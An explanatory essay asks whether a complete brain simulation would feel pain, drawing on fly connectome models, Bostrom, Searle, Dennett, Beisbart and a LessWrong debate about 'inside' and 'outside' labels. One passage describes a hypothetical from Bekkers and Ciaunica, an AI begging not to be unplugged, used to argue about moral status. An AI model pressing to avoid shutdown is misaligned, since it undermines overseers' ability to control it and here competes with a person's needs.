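# Whether a simulated mind has experiences of its own, if "inside" and "outside" a simulation are only labels

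## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A brain simulation is a computer program that tracks how the activity of a brain changes over time. Existing simulations cover very small brains, or large ones in a crude form. Philosophers and others argue about whether a person in a complete simulation of a human brain would have experiences, or whether the program would only describe the experiences such a person would have.

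Suppose a computer simulates a woman named Ruth, including her whole brain, her body and her kitchen. The simulated Ruth stubs her bare toe on a table leg. The program computes the pressure on her toe, simulates the signal travelling up her nerves, updates billions of simulated neurons and works out how her mouth will move. A loudspeaker on the desk then plays the words "Ow, that hurts." The question is whether anything feels pain when this happens.

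The dispute is over whether any feeling accompanies what a simulated person says. Everyone involved accepts that a good enough simulation of Ruth will say whatever Ruth would have said, since that is part of what makes it good.

### One step of a model neuron

Very little happens in a single step of such a program. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of the adult fruit fly's brain from its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Every neuron in the model follows the same rule, called "leaky integrate-and-fire". Each neuron has a voltage that, without input, drifts back to a resting value of −52 millivolts (the leak). Input from other neurons raises the voltage, or lowers it if the sending neuron is inhibitory. When the voltage reaches a threshold of −45 millivolts,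 the neuron fires and the voltage drops back to −52.

In symbols, with v for the voltage and g for the input that has built up, v changes each millisecond by (g − (v + 52)) / 20, and g shrinks each millisecond by a fifth of itself. Whenever an excitatory neuron upstream fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. Take a neuron that happens to sit at −50 millivolts, and let neurons that together make 200 synapses onto it fire at once. Then g jumps to 200 × 0.275 = 55. In steps of one millisecond, which keep the arithmetic simple, the program computes this:

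| Step | Input g | Push from the input | Loss to the leak | New voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | +2.75 | −0.10 | −47.35 |
| 2 | 44.0 | +2.20 | −0.23 | −45.38 |
| 3 | 35.2 | +1.76 | −0.33 | −43.95 |

At the third step the voltage has passed −45, so the program records a spike, resets the voltage, and 1.8 milliseconds later adds to the input of every downstream neuron. With 100 synapses instead of 200, the voltage would have risen to about −46.1 and then fallen without a spike.

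Simulating a brain means doing this for all of its neurons, over and over. No part of the computer has to be at −47.35 millivolts. The chip holds a pattern of charge that represents that number, and the next pattern depends on this one.

The rule leaves out the shape of the neuron, direct electrical junctions between cells, and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. Even so, 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check against real flies were correct (84% when they excluded a screen in which most of the cell types had no effect).

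By October 2026, the fly model had a simulated body. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) steered it with 172,433 model neurons, wired like a fly's brain and nerve cord and all given the same parameters. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, compared with 18% when the wiring was shuffled. Models have reached the human brain's scale in number of neurons, but without a map of its full wiring. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulation software for supercomputers, cites a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped synapse by synapse was about one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread.

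Ruth is a long way off, but people have already begun to ask the same question about flies. In September 2026, hobbyists connected virtual flies to video games, and at least one Reddit user suggested that this amounted to torture. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) answered that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and that most of the demos he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Minnick and colleagues closed that engineering gap within weeks, using two fixed rules to join the network to the body, but this did not show whether the fly feels anything.

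### Experience, simulation, implementation

Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, means there being something it is like, for a system, to be in the state it is in. There is something it is like for an ordinary woman to stub her toe and, presumably, nothing it is like for the table leg. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain or red seems to the one who has it. (Illusionists deny that qualia exist as they seem to, and want an explanation of why we believe in them.)

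A simulation is a computation whose states map onto the states of another system, so that the computation tracks how that system changes. For example, the number −47.35 in the table maps onto a voltage, and the next number maps onto the next voltage. The host world is the one that contains the computer, and the simulated world is the one the computation describes.

Some other definitions make one answer seem more likely. *We are not living in a simulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a simulator as a physical device that helps a human observer derive information about a hypothetical physical system. This makes the simulator an instrument, something like a telescope, and so makes it easy to conclude that it feels nothing. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs, whatever its internal workings, and use "emulation" for one that matches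 the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on Ruth's diary would be a simulation in their sense. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation sounds much more like a second brain, which makes it easier to conclude that it has experiences. Ruth's program is an emulation by this standard, though philosophers still call such programs simulations.

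The distinction matters in practice. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The resulting model walked very much like a fly, but they call it biologically meaningless. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model's inner workings match those of the animal. Similarly, "Ow, that hurts" from a loudspeaker is poor evidence of pain unless one knows how the program came to produce it.

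A physical system implements a computation when it carries that computation out. A computer running Ruth's program implements a computation, but a printout of the program left in a drawer does not. Explaining exactly what makes the difference is harder than it looks, and several arguments about simulated minds depend on the explanation.

Computationalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, including experience. Substrate independence is the claim that the same experience can occur in different materials if they share the same organisation. Anyone who accepts computationalism should also accept substrate independence, because many materials can carry out the same computation. But someone can accept substrate independence without accepting computationalism, as a thought experiment in *We are not living in a simulation* shows. Suppose that only the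 firing of individual synapses matters for experience. A computer calculates when each synapse in a human brain would fire, and a cable carries the signals to millions of tiny spark plugs arranged in the shape of a brain. According to the post, the sparking array would have human-like qualia, but a computer that only calculated which plugs should fire would not. The post adds that real spark plugs are probably too crude for this. The example allows a kind of substrate independence, since metal has replaced cells, but the computation alone is not enough for experience.

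### Bostrom's premise

The most quoted statement of substrate independence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) describes it as the idea that mental states can "supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates", meaning that they depend on a physical basis, which need not be a brain. Bostrom writes that a system can have conscious experiences if it implements the right computational structures and processes, and that silicon processors could in principle do this. In the terms above, this is computationalism as well as substrate independence. He notes that others have argued for the thesis and concedes that it is not beyond controversy, but he takes it "as a given" rather than arguing for it himself.

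He also says that he needs only a weaker version of the thesis, that experience arises whenever a computer replicates the computational processes of a human brain in sufficiently fine detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. This has to be true in fact, but it does not have to be a necessary truth. He does not assume that a program is conscious merely because it behaves like a person.

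Bostrom accepts that brain chemistry matters, but he claims that chemicals smaller than a synapse affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computational activity. Shiu and colleagues found that their fly model was wrong about a cell type called Usnea, and their follow-up experiment suggested that these cells work through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits. This is compatible with Bostrom's premise, because the peptides' effects could be added to the program. The premise does rule out a peptide contributing something to experience beyond its effects on the computation. Experiments on fly feeding can't show whether peptides contribute anything more, because they measure only those effects.

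Bostrom's simulation argument depends on the premise that simulated people have experiences. He gives the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations as pN / (pN + 1), where p is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to become technologically mature, and N is the average number of simulations of their own ancestors that these mature civilisations run. If p is one in a thousand and N is a million, the fraction is 1,000/1,001. He concludes that almost no civilisations become technologically mature, or almost none of those that do run such simulations, or we almost certainly live in one. But the formula counts only observers who have experiences, so if simulated people have none, the fraction is zero however many simulations anyone runs.

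Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, still considers the argument "basically sound". *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues against it, saying that advanced civilisations would find such simulations too dangerous to run. It likewise assumes that simulated people can be conscious, and refers readers who doubt this to the philosopher Claus Beisbart.

### Three senses of "inside"

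People on both sides talk about what happens "inside" a simulation, but the word has three senses. In the physical sense, Ruth's program is inside a computer as a motor is inside a washing machine. The casing contains chips, currents and stored numbers, but no toe. In the second sense, "inside" means in the world that the program describes. The toe, the kitchen and the table leg are inside that world, and it is correct to say that Ruth has stubbed her toe there. In the third sense, "inside" refers to the first-person point of view, which is how the stubbed toe feels to Ruth, if it feels like anything to her.

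Much of the dispute is about the step from the described world to the first-person point of view. "Inside the simulation, it hurts" can mean that the described world contains a woman whose brain is in the state that goes with pain. In that sense, the sentence is true because the scene is set up that way. It can also mean that somebody feels pain, which is what is disputed.

This move is easy to make without noticing. In the comments under *We are not living in a simulation*, one reader defended the reality of simulated gravity by asking others to consider it from the point of view of a simulated moon. Another replied that this assumed the point under debate, which was whether the moon had a point of view. The first reader withdrew the phrase, calling it a figure of speech. The move is usually harder to notice with Ruth, because the woman she is modelled on certainly has a point of view, whereas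 hardly anyone thinks moons do. A computationalist can make the move openly, on the basis of computationalism, but anyone else needs another reason for it.

One side holds that the simulated Ruth is in pain. If pain consists in how a brain is organised and what that organisation does, then running the computation produces pain, just as multiplying 1234 by 5678 on any machine produces a real product rather than a picture of one. Some add what is here called the label argument, that calling the pain only "inside" the simulation describes the speaker's position relative to the simulation and not the pain.

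The other side holds that no one in the simulation feels pain. *Simulation hypothesis and substrate-independence of mental states*, a second forum post, argues that a simulation lets an observer follow how a system develops but does not create that system, so a program could work out exactly what Ruth would feel without anyone feeling it. On this view, subjective experience is not just a confusion, and relabeling "inside" and "outside" cannot settle whether it occurs.

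## Whether a simulated storm is wet, and what that shows about minds

People who deny that the simulated Ruth feels pain often compare her to a simulated rainstorm. The storm doesn't wet the office carpet, so they argue that simulating a brain doesn't put anyone in pain. The comparison is almost fifty years old. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used it early on, but he did not mean it as an argument against machines having feelings.

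### Three uses of the comparison

Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, used a simulated hurricane to explain what scientists want from simulations. Meteorologists enter a description of the conditions, and the program returns a description of what the hurricane does next. The program is in effect a huge list of statements of the form "if A, B and C hold, then R will follow", derived from a theory of hurricanes. Writing it exposes gaps in the theory, and running it gives the meteorologists thousands of storm histories to check for anything implausible. Nobody expects to get wet standing next to the computer, and Dennett compares such an expectation to cowering before the word "lion".

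Dennett then imagines a similar program for pain. The user types that an anvil falls two feet onto the left foot of a person called S, and the computer types back that S jumps about on his right foot, screaming, with a tear in his eye. A sceptic complains that this covers only behaviour. The programmers add nerve activity, memory and attention, then a line stating that S has a pain in his left foot, and finally a description of the pain as it grows from a dull pressure into hot, stabbing flashes. The sceptic still objects that nothing like pain is going on in the computer. Dennett agrees, and remarks that there is no low pressure inside the hurricane computer either. He thinks the sceptic has no real disagreement with this research, which even a dualist could carry out, because it assumes only that a rigorous theory of human psychology is possible.

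The sceptic can then ask for a machine that does what the program describes. Dennett considers this a fairly simple step if the sceptic accepts the theory behind the program. He turns the program into the control system of a robot that trembles, whimpers and reports where it hurts. The sceptic is still not satisfied, and Dennett suggests that he wanted real pain to be synthesised all along, as Friedrich Wöhler synthesised urea in 1828. Dennett asks whether synthetic pain would be like synthetic urea, which is urea, or like artificial flowers, which are not flowers. If pain is essentially biological, bound up with birth, death and reproduction, he thinks the engineer cannot succeed. But he considers intelligence purely functional, like respiration, so he thinks an artificial version is genuine.

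In a footnote, Dennett questions the distinction between describing an action and performing it. Terry Winograd had written a program that answered questions about objects and moved them around, but the objects existed only inside the program. When it "put a cube on the table", it was unclear whether it was performing an action or describing one. Dennett credits the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum with the observation that the same outputs can be descriptions of another system's behaviour on one interpretation and instances of that behaviour on another. If that is right, Ruth's program could describe a woman in pain and also do whatever being in pain consists in.

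The philosopher John Searle gave the comparison its usual modern use in 1980, in a paper attacking the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with one another. To people outside, his answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. He concluded that the program adds no understanding to whatever runs it. Later in the paper, he remarked that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down a neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone. He said that people who expect a simulation of understanding to understand are confusing simulation with duplication, and that the same is true for love and pain.

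Searle distinguished simulating something, which reproduces only its formal pattern, from duplicating it, which reproduces its causal powers. He therefore did not expect a simulated brain to think, just as he did not expect a simulation of lactation to produce milk. He applied this distinction to a program much like Ruth's, one that copies the firing of every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man producing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a vast system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He accepted that machines could think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

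Searle also anticipated the reply that minds process information and storms do not, so perhaps a computer running the right program does exactly what a mind does. He answered that the computer only manipulates symbols, and that the people who program it and read its output supply the meaning. His case therefore rests on the Chinese room and on this claim about symbols. The storm only illustrates the case, so it gives no new reason to someone who finds the Chinese room unconvincing. The Chinese room is also about understanding, and Searle extended its conclusion to pain only in passing.

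A year later, the hurricane appeared in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), a dialogue between three students. Sandy, who studies philosophy, mentions Dennett's example, and Chris, who studies physics, takes it as proof that simulated thought is not thought. Chris points out that no wind tears the computer's memory to bits. Sandy answers that Chris is looking at the wrong level, and that simulated people could get drenched in a simulated hurricane. Sandy adds that links in the computer's memory have broken and variables have changed drastically, which anyone wearing the right "computational glasses" would recognise as devastation. Chris protests that with such glasses one could call anything a hurricane.

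Pat, a biologist, has a better objection. Sandy has compared decoding the computer's memory to hearing Morse code on the radio and recognising that there is a person at the other end. Pat replies that the radio operator really exists, but no storm lies behind the computer's patterns. Sandy admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, although she wavers when she imagines a simulation of every atom. But she says thought is different, because billions of physically different brains all support it. She concludes that what counts must be the abstract pattern, and that any new medium with the same pattern would think too.

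This inference is weaker than it sounds, because human brains differ in detail but are all made of living cells with a blood supply. Their variety is good evidence that thinking survives changes in wiring, but very little evidence that it survives changes in material. Pat asks how anyone could tell that a computer had the same pattern. Sandy appeals to Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. Chris points out that the judge sees only outward behavior.

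### The missing premise

As an argument against Ruth's pain, the comparison with the storm goes like this:

1. A computer that simulates a storm makes nothing wet.
2. In general, a computer that simulates something does not produce what that thing produces.
3. Ruth's program simulates a brain, and what brains produce includes experience.
4. So a computer running Ruth's program does not produce experience.

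One storm is weak support for a general rule that a simulated thing is never the real thing, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a counterexample. A perfect simulation of multiplying two numbers does multiply them. Suppose a program simulates a schoolgirl who works out 1234 × 5678 on paper. Her answer, 7,006,652, is the real answer, and people can use it for anything they could use a "genuine" product for. Aaronson says the same of good arguments and funny jokes. It also holds for poems, because a sonnet written in ink is still the same sonnet when an aeroplane writes it in smoke.

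A 2014 post on the blog Conscious Entities, about an essay by the computationalist Mark O'Brien, gives the example of a simulated flight to Paris. The simulation leaves the traveller at home, but the route it works out is the actual route to Paris, because a route, unlike a visit, doesn't depend on where the traveller is. So whether a simulation has what its target has depends on the property in question.

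To rescue the argument, its defender could replace the general rule with two narrower claims:

- A simulation does not produce physical effects such as wetness, though it can produce things such as products and routes.
- Experience belongs with the weather and not with arithmetic.

Hardly anyone disputes that a simulated storm leaves the carpet dry. But people disagree in Ruth's case about whether simulating experience, like simulating weather, fails to produce the real thing, and the dry carpet isn't evidence either way.

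There are reasons to class experience with arithmetic. Conscious Entities allows that consciousness seems more like a matter of information than of material stuff, and Aaronson thinks that anyone who suspects the hardware matters has the burden of explaining what about it matters and why. But multiplication is an unusually easy case, because a product is nothing more than its numerical relations, so anyone who has the right digits has all of it. Realists about experience doubt that pain is like this. They think one could have all of pain's causes and effects without having the pain. Similarly, a sonnet about grief survives the move from ink to smoke, but neither the ink nor the smoke grieves. The example shows that some things don't depend on their material, but it doesn't show that feelings are among them.

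Conscious Entities takes a middle position. It argues that every simulation reproduces the aspects of its target that someone considers relevant, and that nobody knows which aspects are relevant to consciousness. Assuming that computation can reproduce them therefore begs the question. In the comments, O'Brien replied that he had not assumed this. He wanted only to show that consciousness might not depend on anything physical that a simulation lacks, so the dryness of a simulated waterfall does not rule out a conscious simulation. The examples of the route and the product support this modest claim.

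### What a computer has in common with a brain

Opponents of the view that simulated minds have experiences can make a stronger argument than the storm comparison if they can explain what a computer shares with the thing it simulates. The philosopher Claus Beisbart offers an account of this in *Are We Sims?* (2014), where he describes four ways a simulation can represent its target. Ruth's program solves equations about her brain, which makes it a mathematical model. The equations are exactly true only of an imagined, simplified brain, which is a fictional model of the real one. If the program draws her neurons on a screen, the pictures are a pictorial model. Finally, the computer itself is a material model, a physical object that stands in for the brain much as a scale model stands in for a car.

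He quickly sets aside three of these as places to look for experience. Solving equations about a brain doesn't make a machine resemble one, an imagined brain is not part of the physical world, and pictures on a monitor contain too little detail. The remaining candidate is the computer as a material model, and the question is how much it resembles a brain.

Beisbart supposes that the computer prints a line of numbers for each moment of simulated time. The computer's states just before each printout are c1, c2, c3 and so on. A mapping φ uses the printed numbers to link each computer state to a state of the imagined brain. A second mapping, ψ, links each of these states to a class of states of the real brain, rather than a single state, because the model leaves out detail. If the simulation is good, both mappings preserve order, so when c2 follows c1 in the computer, a brain state in the class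 ψ(φ(c2)) follows one in ψ(φ(c1)). This similarity is real, and it is why scientists can learn about brains from computers.

But the mappings link whole states of the computer to whole states of the brain, and the similarity does not extend to how the parts interact. In Ruth's brain, a neuron fires because other neurons have just sent it signals. In an ordinary computer, the number for that neuron might change because the processor has added the contents of two registers, following an instruction that has no counterpart in the brain. The number may also move from one part of memory to another. Beisbart concludes that the similarity is too limited to give us a reason to expect experience in the computer.

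Beisbart supports this with a dilemma. The computer states that correspond to conscious brain states have nothing simple in common at the level of hardware. He compares the property of belonging to this collection of states with "grue", an artificial property that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Roughly, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Grue is not a sensible basis for predictions, and it would be strange if experience depended on such a contrived property. If instead only natural properties of the hardware matter, a computer simulating a brain is not importantly different from one simulating a galaxy, so anyone who thinks the brain simulation has experiences should think the same of the galaxy simulation.

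Beisbart, arguing against Bostrom, grants substrate independence for the sake of argument but denies that an ordinary computer acquires the right structure by simulating a brain. If he is right, the accuracy of a simulation is no reason to count the people in it as observers, and Bostrom needs another reason to include them in his calculation. Beisbart leaves open that computers might have experiences for different reasons, perhaps because of the calculations themselves. He also sets aside special hardware whose components connect to one another as neurons do, since its structure might be similar enough to a brain's.

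A lot depends on which properties of a computer are natural. A computationalist could describe the machine in terms of the program's variables, and in that description one simulated neuron's voltage does affect another's. O'Brien gave a reply of this kind to a worry raised on Conscious Entities, that in a computer one event causes another only by way of a script. He answered that the physical and logical descriptions are of the same events at two levels. He later used the example of an adding machine built from dominoes. The last domino falls because the one before it knocked it over, but the machine also outputs 4 because it was adding 1 and 3. Beisbart could accept this and still ask why experience should go with the description that mentions adding. Computationalists need to answer him, although neurons, too, are only one level at which to describe a brain.

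### The storm in 2026

The storm still appears in arguments against machine consciousness. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) imagine an AI that begs not to be unplugged while a premature baby needs the only available plug. They argue that unplugging the AI harms nobody, partly because a perfect simulation of a mind does not become a mind, just as a simulated kidney does not filter blood and a simulated storm does not wet the computer. They think that believers in substrate independence confuse simulating a mind with having one.

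On its own, the kidney example repeats the argument from the storm and has the same gap. Bekkers and Ciaunica fill the gap with a theory they call Biological Idealism. According to this theory, experience is fundamental, and only a living body that keeps producing its own parts and its own boundary can be a subject of experience. If the theory is true, the kidney is a fair comparison, because being a subject takes physical work that a description of the work doesn't do. But the example gives someone who rejects the theory no reason to group minds with kidneys instead of calculators. Bekkers and Ciaunica present their verdict on AI as a consequence of the theory. They add that their criterion does not favour any particular material, so a synthetic system that produced itself in the same way would meet it, but they know of no such system.

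In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, a blog post from June 2026, Reichert criticizes people who treat the rainstorm as a decisive objection. He thinks they could mean one of two things. They may be using "simulation" to mean a fake, and so saying that fake consciousness is not real consciousness. This is true by definition, and computationalists don't deny it. Or they may mean that a simulated brain is not a brain and is therefore not conscious. This assumes that consciousness depends on something a simulated brain lacks, which is what they were supposed to show. Reichert takes no position on whether computers could be conscious, and he is equally critical of anyone who assumes that a simulated brain would be.

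He borrows an example from a colleague, Shamil Chandaria. Suppose a computer simulates the hardware of a pocket calculator. The simulated calculator contains no plastic or wires, but people can still do sums with it. Consciousness might be like the sums or like the plastic. Pointing out that the plastic is missing does not show which.

Reichert also thinks that the word "simulation" is a distraction. A weight on a spring and a pendulum making small swings follow the same equation, in which acceleration equals minus a constant times displacement. The constant is the spring's stiffness divided by the weight's mass in the first case, and the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length in the second. A computer that solves the equation can simulate either, depending on how people read the numbers, and there is no fact about which one it is "really" simulating. A computationalist can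 accept this, and would say that Ruth's program feels pain because it carries out the same computation as her brain, whether or not anybody thinks of it as a simulation of Ruth. Reichert concedes that which computation a machine carries out may also depend on interpretation. If so, computationalism has a serious problem, but the rainstorm example doesn't reveal it.

He does think the comparison is useful as a reminder that a simulation doesn't automatically have the properties of what it simulates. He reads the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who links consciousness to life, as using it only for that purpose. Adding detail doesn't make a simulation wet, since a simulation of every molecule in a cloud is as dry as a crude one. So even a perfect simulation of Ruth's brain would not guarantee that anyone feels her stubbed toe. But we can't conclude that her pain isn't real just because it is simulated,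 since the schoolgirl's answer to the multiplication was correct even though she was only a simulation. Ruth's pain might be real in the same way, and to find out whether it is, we would have to know what pain depends on.

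## Two simulated planets and the argument that inside and outside are labels

On 12 April 2011, the LessWrong user dfranke published *We are not living in a simulation*, which argues against the premise that Bostrom takes as given. One of the more than 200 comments on the post sets out the label argument in full.

dfranke's example is simpler than a storm. Imagine a universe that contains nothing but two spheres the size of Jupiter, orbiting each other under Newton's law of gravity. An ordinary PC can work out where they will be at any time. dfranke gives no figures, but they are easy to supply. Let each sphere have Jupiter's mass, 1.9 × 10²⁷ kilograms, and let their centres be 10⁹ metres apart. Then the force between them is

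F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (1.9 × 10²⁷)² / (10⁹)² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ newtons

Each sphere accelerates towards the other at about 0.13 metres per second squared, and they circle each other about once every four and a half days.

The PC stores the figure 2.4 × 10²⁶ in a few bytes of memory, but its own gravitational pull is still that of a small box. A 10-kilogram PC attracts a 70-kilogram user sitting a metre away with a force of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ newtons, roughly the weight of five millionths of a gram. dfranke says that running the program adds nothing to this pull, which is very nearly true. Running it warms the computer, and the added energy increases the computer's mass by around a billionth of a gram, but a simulation of two marbles would warm it just as much.

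dfranke treats this as a case of a general principle, that reasoning about a physical phenomenon is not the same as causing it. Qualia are physical phenomena, according to dfranke, so a program that correctly works out what a person would feel does not thereby feel it. People who think that qualia require a soul should reach the same conclusion, because they have no reason to think that a manufactured computer has one. dfranke infers that a machine that experiences things as humans do must have the form of a human brain, just as a machine that walks as humans do must have the form of a human leg.

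The principle is too weak for that conclusion. Even if a machine doesn't produce something merely by reasoning about it, the machine might produce it in another way, such as through the activity of reasoning itself. One commenter pointed out that reasoning about reasoning does cause reasoning. The reply was that reasoning about puppies also causes reasoning, but no puppies. That is correct, and a computationalist can agree, because if feeling consists in a certain kind of information processing, a computer that does that processing feels, whatever the processing is about.

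Another commenter objected that observing qualia in biological brains doesn't show that nothing else has them. Elsewhere in the thread, dfranke claims only that *human-like* qualia need a human brain, and allows that computers, or even lumps of coal, might have qualia of their own.

dfranke later added a question to the post. Two apples and two oranges are the same in number, and number is an abstract property that many materials can share. Yet if a surgeon replaced the two hemispheres of your brain with two apples, you would become quite ill. So why expect to be unharmed if the replacement shares a different abstract property, that of carrying out the same computation? One commenter answered that a replacement has to do the same work internally and connect to the nerves and the blood in the same way, which apples don't. This explains why a patient with a good replacement would go on walking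 and talking. It doesn't explain why she would go on feeling, and that was what dfranke wanted to know.

### At the simulator, or nowhere

One commenter argued that you need an actual sphere only if you want it to attract things outside the simulation. dfranke took this to mean that the gravity and the qualia both occur inside the simulation, asked where they physically occur, and saw two reasonable answers. The first is that they occur at the simulator, but then the PC should be pulling the furniture towards it with the force of a giant planet. The second is that they occur nowhere, in which case dfranke thinks the commenter has conceded that neither is real.

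The dilemma works for gravity because anyone with a sensitive enough balance can check the first answer and find it false. But no instrument shows that the computer in the office has no qualia, and many computationalists believe that qualia do occur "at the simulator". In a follow-up post, *eight questions for computationalists*, dfranke asked them whether they meant an abstract computation or something a concrete machine does. One chose the concrete machine, in the sense in which a calculator computes 2 + 2, and another wrote that there is no computation without physical operations. On this view, if Ruth's program produces pain, the pain happens in the office, where the chips are. People who hold this view can accept the first answer and don't need the label argument.

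dfranke would say that this confuses two things. We simulate physical things and we compute with abstract symbols, so to call qualia purely computational is to say that they don't exist, since the number 2 doesn't exist either. A commenter replied that apples and processors are also abstractions from whatever physics is ultimately made of, and we don't usually deny that they exist. That seems right to me as far as existence goes—

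though it leaves open whether feeling belongs with such things.

Another commenter in the thread said that real things don't need a location, and gave the electromagnetic field as an example. But that field has a value at every point of our space and moves compass needles here, while the simulated force has no value anywhere in the office.

### Parent and child

The fullest reply to dfranke rejects the demand for a place in our world. Its author calls dfranke's question a product of bias and proposes replacing the words "real" and "simulated" with "parent" universe and "child" universe. The author argues that gravity in each universe acts only within that universe. A simulated black hole doesn't swallow the computer, and turning the computer upside down during a game of SimCity, in which the player runs a simulated town, doesn't make the inhabitants fall into the sky.

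The force that holds a certain inhabitant to the ground is located on Oak Street, between the park and the corporate tower. The author thinks a force in the child universe needs a location only in that universe. Calling it unreal because it has no location in ours is as parochial as an inhabitant of the town searching every street, failing to find dfranke, and concluding that dfranke doesn't exist.

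The reply shows that if something has no effects here, it doesn't follow that it has none anywhere. But the comparison with the searching townsman gives no reason to think that the simulated force exists. We know that the townsman is wrong because we have independent evidence of dfranke, who writes forum posts. Our only evidence about the town is the program and what it displays.

The claim that neither universe's gravity acts on the other also depends on how people build the device. Another commenter called for a version of SimCity on a phone with an accelerometer, a sensor that registers which way is down. With suitable programming, turning that phone over would tip the inhabitants into the sky. An engineer could also make the simulated force affect our world by using it to set the speed of a motor.

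SimCity was perhaps a poor example. One commenter doubted that anything in the game counts as gravity, and compared its inhabitants to an astronaut held to the hull of a shuttle by magnetic boots. The two-sphere program at least uses Newton's law of gravity.

Describing the simulation and our world as two universes also obscures a difference between gravity and thought. Someone would have to supply an actual sphere to get the gravitational effects of a simulated one in our world, but printing out what a simulated philosopher writes is enough to get the effects of her thought. The commenter whose view dfranke had summed up raised this as a correction and took it to favour simulated qualia, because if a simulated philosopher writes a paper describing her qualia, her having them would explain the paper. That might be the explanation, but if the program copied the brain of someone who has qualia,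 that would also explain the paper.

### What Lewis's other worlds have that a simulation may lack

The philosopher David Lewis defended a view that sounds much like the parent and child reply, most fully in a 1986 book. He thought that the word "actual" works like "here". Someone in Leeds who says "here" means Leeds, someone in Lima means Lima, and neither city is objectively "here". Lewis believed that other possible worlds exist in the same way as ours, and that some contain people of flesh and blood. In his view, those people are right to call their own world actual, just as we are right to call ours actual.

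If Ruth's kitchen were in a world of that kind, her pain would be as real as anyone's. But explaining what "actual" means doesn't show that any such worlds exist. The man in Lima can say "here" because Lima exists. Lewis had to argue separately that other worlds exist, and he did so on the ground that assuming them helps explain much else in philosophy. With a simulation, we have a computer and the world its program describes, and the dispute is about whether that world is anything more than a description.

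Lewis also holds that things belong to the same world if they are related in space or time, and that nothing in one world causes anything in another. The computer that runs Ruth's program stands on a desk, and somebody switched it on last Tuesday, so by Lewis's standard all the physical parts of the simulation belong to our world. He would accept that a flesh-and-blood woman exactly like Ruth stubs her toe in some other world, but she stubs it whether or not anybody here runs a program. Her pain is therefore no evidence that running the program causes pain.

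Lewis considered rival theories on which possible worlds are representations, something like complete stories or pictures. A donkey can talk in such a story without any donkey anywhere talking. A simulated world looks more like these representations than like Lewis's own worlds. It differs from a story because the computer goes through a series of states, which computationalists think is enough to make a mind. They need a separate argument for that, because Lewis's treatment of "actual" doesn't contain one.

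### Differences that remain after the renaming

A word that only marks the speaker's position refers to something different when a speaker somewhere else uses it. "Here" passes this test, but "host" and "simulated" fail it. If Ruth's program included all the facts about the office, the simulated Ruth would say that the computer in the office runs her kitchen and that nothing in her kitchen runs the office. Even "parent" and "child" fail the test, because a woman is her mother's daughter no matter who is speaking.

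One lasting difference is that the simulation depends on the computer. The simulated spheres stop orbiting if someone unplugs the PC, but the PC keeps running if someone deletes the spheres. Another is that a programmer can double a sphere's mass by typing a number, or restore Monday's backup, while nothing in the simulated world has this control over the programmer. Neither difference is a convention, but neither gives much reason to deny that Ruth feels pain. An ordinary woman's pain is real while it lasts, even though her brain depends on her heart and an anaesthetist can switch her experience off and on.

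The encoding is harder to dismiss. The PC's memory holds numbers, and a programmer's notes label one of them a mass in kilograms and another a distance in metres. As with Reichert's spring and pendulum, the same numbers could describe something else, such as two beads with opposite electric charges, so whether the program is about gravity depends partly on who reads them. The real Jupiter attracts its moons however anyone describes it. The address on Oak Street has the same weakness as the program, since it is an address only for someone who reads the memory as a map of a town.

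A commenter who defended the reality of simulated gravity worried that a simulated moon's position can be encoded in many ways, with no clear reason to count any of them as its real motion. The commenter's first answer was that the program makes the moon approach the spheres however anyone encodes its position. The second was that events are real only if they are causally connected. If you imagine a leprechaun throwing a ball into the air and then imagine that the ball stays up, you haven't created a world without gravity, because the first thought didn't cause the second. In a simulation, by contrast, the code produces the motion.

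This useful standard has an odd result for dfranke's own example. The orbits of two bodies have an exact solution, so the PC doesn't need to follow the spheres from moment to moment. If a user asks about day three, it can use a formula to calculate that the spheres have gone about two-thirds of the way round. If the user then asks about day two, it uses the formula again, so no simulated position causes any other. A second program might move the spheres forward one minute at a time, calculating each position from the last. It would give almost the same answers, but its simulated positions would be causally connected. Ruth's program resembles this second one, because nobody has a formula that gives the state of her brain next Thursday without calculating the states in between.

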